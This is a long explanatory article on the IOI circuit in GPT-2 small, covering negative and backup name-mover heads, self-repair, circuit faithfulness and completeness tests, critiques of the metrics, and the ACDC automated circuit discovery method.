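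In the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". In the IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score too. This makes the model's prediction worse, because the correct answer here is the repeated word.

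Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, the team calculated what head 10.7 would output if it attended only to that token. For about 85% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. The team also calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given word. For about 96% of the vocabulary, it was that same word.

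To estimate how much of the head's behavior this explains, the team removed everything from 10.7 except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered the score of the token attended to. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As a baseline, they did the same with the head's whole direct contribution averaged out. The share explained is

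1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the whole direct contribution averaged out)

which came to 76.9%.

That figure is high for a component of a language model, but it depends on the measure. The share was 45% when the team instead used the change in the model's prediction error on each token, ignoring its sign. Many other heads in the last layers also scored above 50% when the team applied the two halves of the procedure to them separately, so a score well above zero is not distinctive. A stricter test, which recalculated the head's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier word, recovered 25%, or 61% after the team grouped related words and fitted adjustments for each token. The head evidently suppresses repetition, but these results show that the simple account of what triggers it is incomplete.

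Copy suppression explains why the negative heads weaken in the IOI experiment. With the name movers removed, the negative heads have much less of a prediction of "Mary" to suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by replacing only the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from the three-name sentences. The negative heads' extra attention to "Mary" over the first "John" then fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and almost zero for head 11.10.

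The team then calculated each later part of the model's share of the repair by dividing its change in contribution by the sum of all the changes. The two negative heads accounted for 39%, and other parts, including the backups, accounted for the rest.

In the original experiment, Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 went from harmful to helpful, which remains unexplained. Less suppression should only bring its harmful effect closer to zero. The remaining attention difference of 0.08 still favors "Mary", which would leave a slight negative effect.

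McDougall and colleagues found some support for the original guess that training produces such a head because it helps the model hedge. Removing 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident overall to slightly underconfident. However, they note that this could be a side effect, and that the head may instead have developed to counter crude copying by earlier layers.

### Repair without any repairing part

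Some self-repair needs no special heads at all. The final layer norm divides the residual stream by a number, S, that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Rushing and Nanda point out that removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing else downstream, the change in the answer's score is

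(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

The first term is the repair. If S/S′ is 1.02 and the answer's logit is 10 higher than another word's, the rescaling alone increases the difference by 0.2.

They measured this and other kinds of repair on ordinary text in several families of models, mostly using a million tokens per model and removing one head at a time. On average, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of the removed head's direct effect. They consider this figure rough because they looked only at the 2% of tokens where each head mattered most and capped extreme values.

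Rushing and Nanda also found that individual neurons in the last MLP layer contribute to the repair. These neurons normally oppose a head's output and oppose it less when the head is removed. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt, and in one small model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The amount of repair varied so much from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss, that they doubted it had any single explanation.

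But rescaling does not explain most of the IOI backups' increase in importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the IOI knockout while holding the rescaling factors at their normal values. The backups kept about 80% of their increase, while other heads lost most of theirs.

### Whether the backups switch on

Measurements by Gong and colleagues suggest that the eight IOI backup heads, as a group, were already helping before the name movers were removed, although the researchers describe them as "dormant". On their prompts, the backups directly contributed 0.57 to the intact model's logit difference of 2.57, which is more than a fifth. Removing the name movers roughly tripled the backups' direct contribution, to 1.68, and lowered the logit difference to 2.29.

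The increase matters to the model's performance. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects added together. The increase also grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether they could find the backups without knowing which name is correct. They measured how much removing each head changed the model's predictions, first with the name movers present and then with them gone, and ranked the heads by how much this effect increased. A randomly chosen backup from the original list ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that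 did similar damage, the ranking no longer picked out the backups, so the backups' response is specific to the name movers.

The eight top-ranked heads differed from the original eight and seem to do more of the repair. Holding them at their normal outputs caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the original list. When added to a circuit that lacked backups, they also brought its response to losing the name movers closer to the whole model's than the original list did. The backup effect is therefore well established, but the 2022 list is only one approximation of which heads produce it.

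Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that a repairing part always responds to the earlier part in the same way, so a knockout only makes the response visible and doesn't switch anything on. They tested this by varying the earlier part's signal gradually instead of deleting it.

Most of their experiments use a task in which a model judges statements true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact asserted, so that one is true and the other false. The researchers found one or two neurons in each model that carry much of the verdict. If such a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they can set it to

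m − (λ/2) × Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is a′ − a. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement it is, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on one statement and 5 on the other, so that m is 4 and Δ is 2. An ordinary knockout that sets the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = 4, which exaggerates the signal fourfold instead of removing it. Averaging avoids the worst of this exaggeration, but its strength still varies from one pair of statements to the next.

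If a later part switched on after a failure, its contribution should stay level as λ falls and then rise beyond some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues instead found something close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the earlier signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A negative γ means the part contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 neurons and similar units they tested across four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at other values within the natural range, with a typical error of about 9% of a unit's range.

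The figures from Gong and colleagues show how the same fixed rule could give a backup head a modest contribution before a knockout and a large one after it. If removing the name movers corresponded to λ = 0, "own" would be 1.68 and γ would be −1.11, which gives 0.57 in the intact model. This is only an illustration, since the two studies measure contributions differently.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the idea on the IOI circuit. Of the ten heads that their intervention could reach, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes, and three did not. This is good evidence against a hidden switch in those seven heads, but most of the detailed work concerns a different task in larger models. The researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. Even a perfect linear fit would describe how a head responds without explaining what it computes.

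Later parts of a model often counteract earlier ones even when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Removing a layer from such a model would also remove the need for the next layer's correction, and the resulting change could look like repair.

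GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi were the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot account for the IOI backups. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain why they lack it, since GPT-2 and Phi-3 both include dropout in their designs. If so, dropout suppresses one kind of mutual correction between layers, which is further reason to doubt that dropout explains self-repair in general.

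### What the backups respond to

McDougall and colleagues partly explained how the name movers' copying affects the backups. They combined the weights that determine what a name mover writes with the weights that determine where a later head attends, and checked the result for 141 names. When a name mover copies a name, the backups attend less to that name and the negative heads attend more to it. Removing the name movers therefore lets the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

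McDougall and colleagues could not identify which signal in the name movers' output has this effect. They tested the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "Mary", since it records that the model is already predicting her name. When they removed this direction from what the later heads received, most backups behaved much as before. Adding more of it also failed to reduce the backups' attention in the way adding the name mover's full output would be expected to. The backups must respond to something else that the name movers write.

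Rushing and Nanda propose a broader explanation, in which many heads can do the same job. In their account, an early part of the model produces a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so and produces a second signal that the job is done, which keeps later heads from copying it too. If the first head is removed, the second signal is missing and a later head copies the name. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis because each layer improves on a running guess at the answer.

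Two observations support it. The backups sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when no heads have been removed, so copying seems to be part of their normal work. They also started copying names when the researchers gave them the same input that the name movers receive, skipping everything in between. The terms "name mover" and "backup" would then describe which head acts first on the IOI sentences, not two different kinds of head.

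The hypothesis does not fit every part of the circuit. Rushing and Nanda note that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to have backups of this sort, perhaps because the model always needs those heads. The hypothesis also gives a plausible role to only some of the eight heads on the original list, those that behave like name movers. It does not explain why 10.2 and 11.9 normally copy both names, or why 11.2 favors the wrong one.

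## How the explanation was tested for completeness, and where it fell short

A circuit without any backup heads can reproduce GPT-2 small's preference for Mary almost exactly, so a close match with the model doesn't show that a circuit contains every part that matters. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, minimality and completeness. It did reasonably well on the first two but failed the hardest version of the completeness test.

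### The three tests

All three tests compare average logit differences. F(M) is the whole model's average, 3.56. F(C) is the average for the circuit C, with every head outside it knocked out. A backslash means "without", so F(C \ K) is the circuit's average after the team also knocks out a set of heads K.

- Faithfulness means that the circuit performs like the model. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
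- Completeness means that the two still perform alike when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small.
- Minimality means that the circuit has no idle heads. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. This is the difference that removing v makes once K is already gone.

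The paper illustrates the need for completeness with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running in parallel. The model gets the answer right if either circuit does. An explanation that includes only C₁ is perfectly faithful, because C₁ alone performs as well as the model, but it misses half of the mechanism. A researcher can expose this by setting K = C₁ and knocking out those heads in both the circuit and the model. The circuit then has no heads left and can't do the task, while the model still has C₂ and performs as well as before. The incompleteness score is therefore about as large as the model's whole logit difference.

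Minimality needs a set K for a similar reason. If the researcher has found both circuits and removes one head from C₁, the answer stays the same because C₂ still produces it, so the head looks unnecessary. If the researcher first removes C₂ as the set K, removing that head breaks the only remaining circuit.

The negative name movers are a real example of this. Removing head 11.10 alone raises the IOI circuit's logit difference only from 3.10 to 3.13, and removing 10.7 alone raises it to 3.27. Removing both raises it to 4.07, so each head largely compensates for the loss of the other.

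### What the circuit scored

The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, leaving a gap of 0.46. This is well short of the 99% that some writers later demanded of such explanations. The 87% also includes the MLPs' contribution, since the team left them all running.

Completeness was much harder to check, because a set of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and testing each one means running many sentences through both the circuit and the model. The team looked for bad cases in three ways. It removed ten randomly chosen subsets, removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and ran a greedy search that built the subset K one head at a time. At each step, the search drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and added to K the one that made the most difference.

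The circuit and the model stayed close under the random and whole-class removals, but the greedy search found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit also recovered 87% of that difference, but the two figures match by coincidence. A gap of 3.09 is nearly as bad as the one in the imaginary example, where the explanation leaves out an entire working circuit.

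Wang and colleagues list four of the sets that the search found. One consists of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous token head 2.2. The researchers found these mixtures hard to interpret and left them for future work. All four sets include at least one induction head and at least one previous token head, which may be a clue that GPT-2 small also detects the repeated name in ways the circuit leaves out.

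Sets with a larger gap may exist, since a greedy search can easily miss the largest one. The search also may not have targeted that gap. The main text describes it as maximizing the incompleteness score, but the procedure in the appendix picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score.

The team defined completeness as agreement between the circuit and the full model under every knockout, and by that definition the circuit is incomplete. One can still reasonably defend it as a description of the undamaged model. Normal use of GPT-2 small doesn't involve removing five assorted heads, and the model's reaction to such damage may reveal little about how it usually works, especially when later parts compensate for earlier ones.

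In the minimality test, every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K, though the effects varied widely.

| Head v | Class | Heads already removed (K) | Circuit with v | Circuit without v | Effect, as share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 5.5 | Induction | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
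| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | Name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

This is a lenient test, because the team could choose a different K for each head and needed only one that worked, so a head would have to be almost inert to fail. The score also ignores the direction of the effect. That makes sense for the negative heads, which the team included because they lower the logit difference, but it also let head 9.6 pass even though removing it improved the circuit. The other two name movers were already gone, and the backup heads may have more than made up for the loss.

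The appendix also lists a logit difference of 2.62 for the complete circuit, in the entry for head 9.9, where K is empty. The faithfulness result implies 3.10, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

### A simpler circuit with a smaller gap

For comparison, the team tested a "naive" circuit of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It left out the backup and negative name movers.

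The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, less than a quarter of the full circuit's. It matched the model better on this measure with half as many heads, though the paper describes the two scores as comparable. The match is probably closer because the naive circuit's omissions offset each other, since the negative heads lower the logit difference and the backups raise it. Anyone who judged circuits by faithfulness alone would choose the naive one and miss the other 13 heads.

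The full circuit did better than the naive circuit on the easier completeness tests. When the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the model performed much better than the naive circuit, which had no backup heads to take over. Adding 13 heads made the explanation hold up under these removals. It made little difference in the worst cases found by greedy search, where the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

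### Causal scrubbing and peer review

Redwood researchers had meanwhile developed a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which the IOI team came to consider a more robust way to validate a circuit than its own three criteria. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with those from other sentences wherever the explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

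Causal scrubbing is harder to pass than a mean-ablation test for two reasons. It substitutes activations from other sentences, which may carry information about the wrong name, whereas an averaged output carries little information about any particular name. Scrubbing also tests the connections between heads. In the team's knockout tests, a head in the circuit could influence any later part of the model, but under scrubbing it can act only through the connections in the explanation.

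One of the paper's authors later tested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and posted the results in a forum comment. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. This version placed no restrictions on the MLPs along any path in the circuit. A stricter version allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads and limited what the name movers' keys and values could depend on. It kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points. If the logit differences are roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would have preferred the wrong name about a fifth of the time in the looser version and more than a third of the time in the stricter one.

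These results are informal and the author gave few details, but they suggest that the list of heads is more reliable than the connections drawn between them, and that 87% overstates how much the explanation covers.

Reviewers at ICLR had raised related concerns. One objected to the paper's definition of indirect object identification and to its use of the mean logit difference instead of a mean absolute difference. The choice matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the mean difference. If a circuit scores 2 too high on one sentence and 2 too low on another, the gap between the averages is zero, although the average absolute error is 2.

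The program chairs asked for a more critical discussion of the paper's limitations and told the authors to justify their claims and assumptions or stop overstating them. In the full paper's introduction, Wang and colleagues write that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

Researchers who defend averages argue that an explanation of why a model succeeds doesn't have to reproduce its noise. Even an untrained model with random parameters gives different scores to different sentences, and explaining that variation would teach us little. But this defense fails if the purpose is to understand the model's mistakes, because an average can hide mistakes on particular sentences.

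### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues ran their three tests only on the original kind of sentence, in which the giver's name occurs twice and the receiver's once. The three-step procedure gives no answer when both names occur twice, and they used this to construct adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. After introducing John and Mary, they added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives her something. For comparison, they also tried adding a sentence about John.

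| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of correct name | Wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the receiver | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Repeating Mary's name raised the error rate more than thirtyfold, while an extra repetition of John's name slightly lowered it. The added sentence alone therefore did not cause the errors, which is good evidence that the model relies on repetition to tell the two people apart. The team had also made a correct prediction from the circuit, although it acknowledged that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit. One author took about an hour to think of them.

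The same result is hard to reconcile with the three-step procedure. If the model only discarded repeated names, it would have no basis for choosing between John and Mary and should be wrong about half the time, but it was right on more than three quarters of the sentences. Wang and colleagues saw that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but they could not fully explain what the model was doing.

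They had also tested only the model on these sentences, not the circuit. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested both, using 200 sentences of each kind. It measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so a perfect score is 1.

| Sentences | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness ratio |
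|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Receiver named twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Receiver named three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

A logit difference of 2.118 means that the model gives the right name about 89% of the two names' combined probability. The model does worse on these sentences than on the original ones, but it still usually favors the right name. The circuit's score changes much less than the model's, even though the circuit's supposed procedure should fail on these sentences.

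Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test it. The circuit includes each head at only one position in the sentence, which for the duplicate token and induction heads is the second "John". At every other position, including the second "Mary", the test replaces those heads' outputs with averages. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, and they steer the name movers away from "John".

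In the whole model, both signals get through, and S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", whereas in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking" and describe it as a by-product of the knockouts. By choosing what to knock out, the researchers in effect decided in advance which repeated name the circuit should suppress. This causes no problem on the original sentences, where only one name repeats, so it was discovered only when someone changed them.

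The researchers then searched for new circuits using the new sentences and found all the same heads. The connections overlapped with the original circuit's by 92% when the receiver's name occurred twice and by 85% when it occurred three times. The differences were additional connections from the extra words. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well.

That conclusion is fair about which heads take part, and it eases the worry that the circuit might be specific to 15 templates. But the three-step procedure, which describes what the heads compute, carries over to new sentences less well than the list of heads does. When Mary's name occurs three times and John's twice, a rule that suppresses the most repeated name would choose John, yet the model still favors Mary on average.

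### Names and objects on which GPT-2 small fails

The procedure also treats all names alike, but GPT-2 small does better with some than with others. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran the model on about nine million sentences, covering every combination of the original names, places and objects in the templates where the giver's name comes first. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them, or about 125,000.

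Many of the errors involved particular names. When Lisa was the giver and Katie the receiver, the average logit difference was only 0.018, so the model had almost no preference for the right name. It also did poorly when Lisa gave something to Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay, with averages between 0.2 and 0.3. When Lisa gave something to anyone else, the average was about 1.8, half the overall figure that Wang and colleagues reported.

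The circuit contains heads that detect a repeated token and heads that copy a name, but these don't explain why Lisa and Katie are harder for GPT-2 small to tell apart than Mary and John. Larger models make far fewer of these errors. On the same sentences, ronakrm found error rates of only 0.044% for GPT-2 medium and 0.064% for GPT-2 large, with no obvious pattern in the names.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of 300 IOI prompts right. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues found, but the original paper's figure is 99.3%. The 2026 audit used a stricter test. Wang and colleagues checked only whether "Mary" scored higher than "John", while the audit had the model generate the next three tokens and counted a success only if the first word was "Mary". If the model writes "the" or "her",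 it fails the audit, although it may still score "Mary" higher than "John".

The figures are therefore compatible. In the original study, the correct name had an average probability of only 49%, so another word could often rank first. The audit's measure is closer to what a user of the model would see, while the original measure isolates the choice that the circuit is meant to explain.

Most of the audit's failures came from prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these 45 prompts (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of the prompts with other objects. Across five different sets of prompts that the researchers generated, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93.3%. Since people talk about "the keys to the car" as well as giving the keys to Mary, the model may often have continued with "the" instead of a name. The audit's scoring does not separate such answers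 from cases in which the model chose John.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that a sparse autoencoder feature related to cryptographic keys might be disrupting the task, because it was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. But when they removed the feature, accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature was also the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five sets of prompts. It does not explain why the object matters, although their finding that the object matters is solid.

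### How much the scores depend on the test

Even on the original sentences, the circuit's 87% depends on how the team carried out the knockouts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with several other methods that a researcher might reasonably have chosen. Its faithfulness ranged from below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name, to above 100%, which means that it outperformed the model. They varied three main choices:

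- What to knock out. Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads but knocked out whole heads when they tested the circuit. Cutting every connection outside the circuit instead gave substantially higher scores.
- What to put in its place. Activations from a single three-name sentence gave lower scores than an average over many.
- Whether position matters. Wang and colleagues tied each head in the circuit to one position in the sentence. Scores were lower when the test did not distinguish between positions.

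Cutting connections at specific positions corresponds most closely to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. The median score with that method was well over 100%, which is a poor result. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors Mary more strongly than the full model does, so it is probably missing parts that weaken that preference.

The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences first. Suppose the model scores 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 2 and the model's is 2.25, so the circuit recovers 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score also rose substantially when they averaged the per-sentence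 percentages.

Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this extreme when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it. But the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few outliers cannot explain. The circuit did better when the giver's name came first than when the receiver's did. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

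They argue that a knockout method partly defines the task, so a score has no clear meaning unless the method is also specified. They do not conclude that the circuit is wrong. They demonstrate the problem with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its workings were known. One of its connections carries information about position that is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary if researchers replace its activity with activity from another input, because nothing changes, but it seems essential if they replace the activity with zero, because the model loses the information. Both results are correct, since only the second method tests whether the model needs information that is the same for every input.

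This gives defenders of the IOI circuit a partial reply. Wang and colleagues had a good reason to average over three-name sentences, because they wanted to explain how the model chooses between two names, not how it decides to output a name at all. Explaining that decision too would require using zeros. But the task does not determine whether to average before or after calculating percentages, and Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit described as a set of connections needs a test that cuts connections.

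### Whether an untrained network can pass

Another criticism concerns what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Causal abstraction is a framework for answering this question. Researchers write down an algorithm, look for its variables inside the network, and check whether changing them affects the output as the algorithm predicts. For IOI, one variable might record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Researchers can take the internal state for this variable from a sentence in which the giver comes second and insert it while the network processes a new sentence. The network should then output the name that appears first in the new sentence.

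A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually train a function, called an alignment map, to find it. The map converts the network's internal state into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) proved that a map of unlimited complexity can match almost any algorithm to almost any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network's internal state preserves all the information in the input. A complex enough map can use this information to perform the algorithm's computation itself.

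The researchers then tried this on IOI with open Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. In randomly initialized models, which cannot do the task at all, complex maps made the output change as the algorithm predicted in essentially every case, even on sentences not used to train the maps. With linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the internal state, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

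The result seriously weakens any claim that rests only on a flexible map and a high score. It matters less for the original IOI work, because Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of actual heads and trained no map. A randomly initialized GPT-2 small should also have no consistent preference for Mary over John, so their faithfulness test would have no meaningful logit difference to recover.

Defenders of causal abstraction accept that the choice of map matters. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define implementation relative to a suitable class of maps, so a match under an unrestricted map would not by itself establish implementation. They note that linear maps have been enough to find variables in language models across many tasks. At the time, they knew of no case where a large pretrained language model stored such a variable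 nonlinearly.

Restricting researchers to linear maps does not entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with one added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it has no effect on the model. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that the model uses to choose between "is" and "are". Interventions through the map then make the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb is plural. They found similar false variables in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, but did not test IOI.

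A similar dispute arose over an earlier illusion of this kind, which involved directions that normally do not affect a model's output. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using such directions does not by itself make an intervention flawed.

Geiger and colleagues suggest approaching these questions through generalization and prediction. For the randomly initialized Pythia models, the maps already worked on new sentences with the same structure as the old ones, which is a mild test of generalization. Sentences with a different structure, such as those that repeat both names, would be a harder test.

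## What the analysis cost in human labour and what software has taken over

No one seems to have published how many hours or person-months the IOI analysis took. Wang and four co-authors thank eleven other people for feedback in their paper, but they do not state when the work began or how long it lasted.

The authors' websites narrow the range a little. Variengien lists an internship at Redwood Research that began in August 2022, and the full paper came out in early November, so he spent at most about three months on it before then. Conmy finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge and joined Redwood in 2022. Neither site gives a start date for the project, and Wang may have been working on it before the other two arrived. Shlegeris was Redwood's chief technology officer and Steinhardt had a post at UC Berkeley, so both probably had other work to do. Multiplying five authors by three months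 would therefore give a misleading total.

Figures from related projects don't show how much labour the original analysis took. A Google DeepMind team spent many months on a circuit in Chinchilla, but Chinchilla is far larger than GPT-2 small. A July 2023 grant record titled *Arthur Conmy* lists $52,000 for six months of interpretability research with Nanda. Conmy was then studying why the negative name movers exist, so the grant paid for later work, not the original analysis.

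### The stages of the work

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine that the IOI project shared with several other circuit projects. Researchers choose a behavior, a set of prompts and a measure of success. They decide how finely to divide the model, then run patching experiments to discard the parts that the behavior doesn't need. Then they work out what the remaining parts do, and they often start again with slightly different prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a similar cycle that ends with validation and restarts if validation fails. The work therefore has four stages: choosing the behavior and building a dataset, finding which heads matter, working out what each one does, and validating the whole circuit.

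The IOI team described picking the task as a large part of its work. In late 2022 Redwood Research reported a preliminary attempt to explain a less convenient task, how a model chooses between "is" and "was". The choice seemed to depend on a huge number of small effects, and Shlegeris guessed that this was more typical of language models than IOI. A team that had started there might have worked just as hard and found no circuit to report.

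The researchers alternated between finding the heads and explaining them. The experiments were quick, because a researcher can rerun a model exactly with one thing changed, and Redwood had built a software library for this. Deciding what to test took more effort. One Redwood researcher wrote that hunches are easy to come up with but hard to test well, and that the typical result is "I was kind of right but also kind of wrong". A careless test can lead a researcher to reject a hunch that is partly correct.

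The team's early knockouts were misleading because they used averages from sentences that all repeat a name, which made the circuit's seven induction and duplicate token heads look nearly useless. The team had used the same averages to measure faithfulness, completeness and minimality, so the mistake affected all three tests. The code had run correctly, and only someone who expected those heads to matter would have noticed a problem.

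Replicating known results takes much less time than discovering them. Redwood planned a research residency called REMIX for the winter of 2022–23, open to people with no interpretability experience. Its draft schedule gave participants four days to practise with the library and simpler models, then Friday to replicate some of the IOI results. If newcomers could do that in a day, most of the original effort must have gone into finding out what to look for.

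Much was still unexplained when the paper came out. On the page for Nanda's walkthrough, Variengien listed eight open questions and Conmy suggested two more projects. Several of these topics, such as the position signal and the cause of the backup effect, later became the subjects of separate papers. Explaining the same 26 heads more fully has taken a good deal of work beyond the original analysis.

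Redwood first tried to speed up this kind of research by adding people. It expected REMIX to take 30 to 50 participants, each for at least a month. Redwood said it had previously been hard to rely on results from so many people because there was no clear standard of evidence, and it hoped causal scrubbing would supply one. Variengien led a team of ten residents and supervised a study of how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. REMIX also supported the work on automating the search.

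### How ACDC searches for a circuit

Conmy and colleagues considered manual inspection a major obstacle to analyzing larger models and more complicated behaviors. Their Automatic Circuit DisCovery algorithm, ACDC, automates the second stage, the search for the parts and connections that matter. A researcher gives it a graph of the model, prompts that produce the behavior, matching prompts that don't, and a threshold, τ. For IOI, the matching prompts were three-name sentences like those the original team had used. The algorithm then runs as follows:

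1. Start with H, a copy of the full graph G, and sort its parts from the output back to the input.
2. Take the first part and go through the connections that lead into it.
3. Cut one connection temporarily, by giving the receiving part what that connection would carry on a three-name sentence. Connections cut earlier stay cut.
4. Compare the resulting predictions with the full model's. If the cut has made the match worse by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the connection.
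5. Continue with the next connection, and then with the next part, until the search reaches the input. Whatever remains is the circuit.

The test in step 4 is

D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, averaged over the prompts. For the main IOI run, the researchers set τ to 0.0575. Suppose the reduced graph has a divergence of 0.20 at some point. A cut that raises it to 0.23 adds only 0.03, so it becomes permanent. If the next cut would raise it to 0.31, that adds 0.08, and the algorithm restores the connection.

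This is the same backward trace the IOI team did by hand, except that a fixed rule determines which effects are large enough to follow. But the rule limits only the damage from each deletion, not the total, so many small losses can add up. It also never reverses a deletion. In the IOI paper's imaginary model with two identical circuits, ACDC would delete one and keep the other, so its result would be faithful but incomplete.

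### How much of the IOI circuit ACDC recovered

ACDC's main run took 8 minutes on a single Nvidia A100, a processor common in data centers. It kept nine of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had found, missed the other 17, and added none from outside their circuit. The nine heads were enough to do the task.

Eight minutes is a favorable figure, partly because the run used only 50 sentences from one template and did not separate each head's query, key and value inputs. Separating them would have made the graph larger. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours. The researchers also started with a suitable task, two matching sets of sentences and a published answer to check against.

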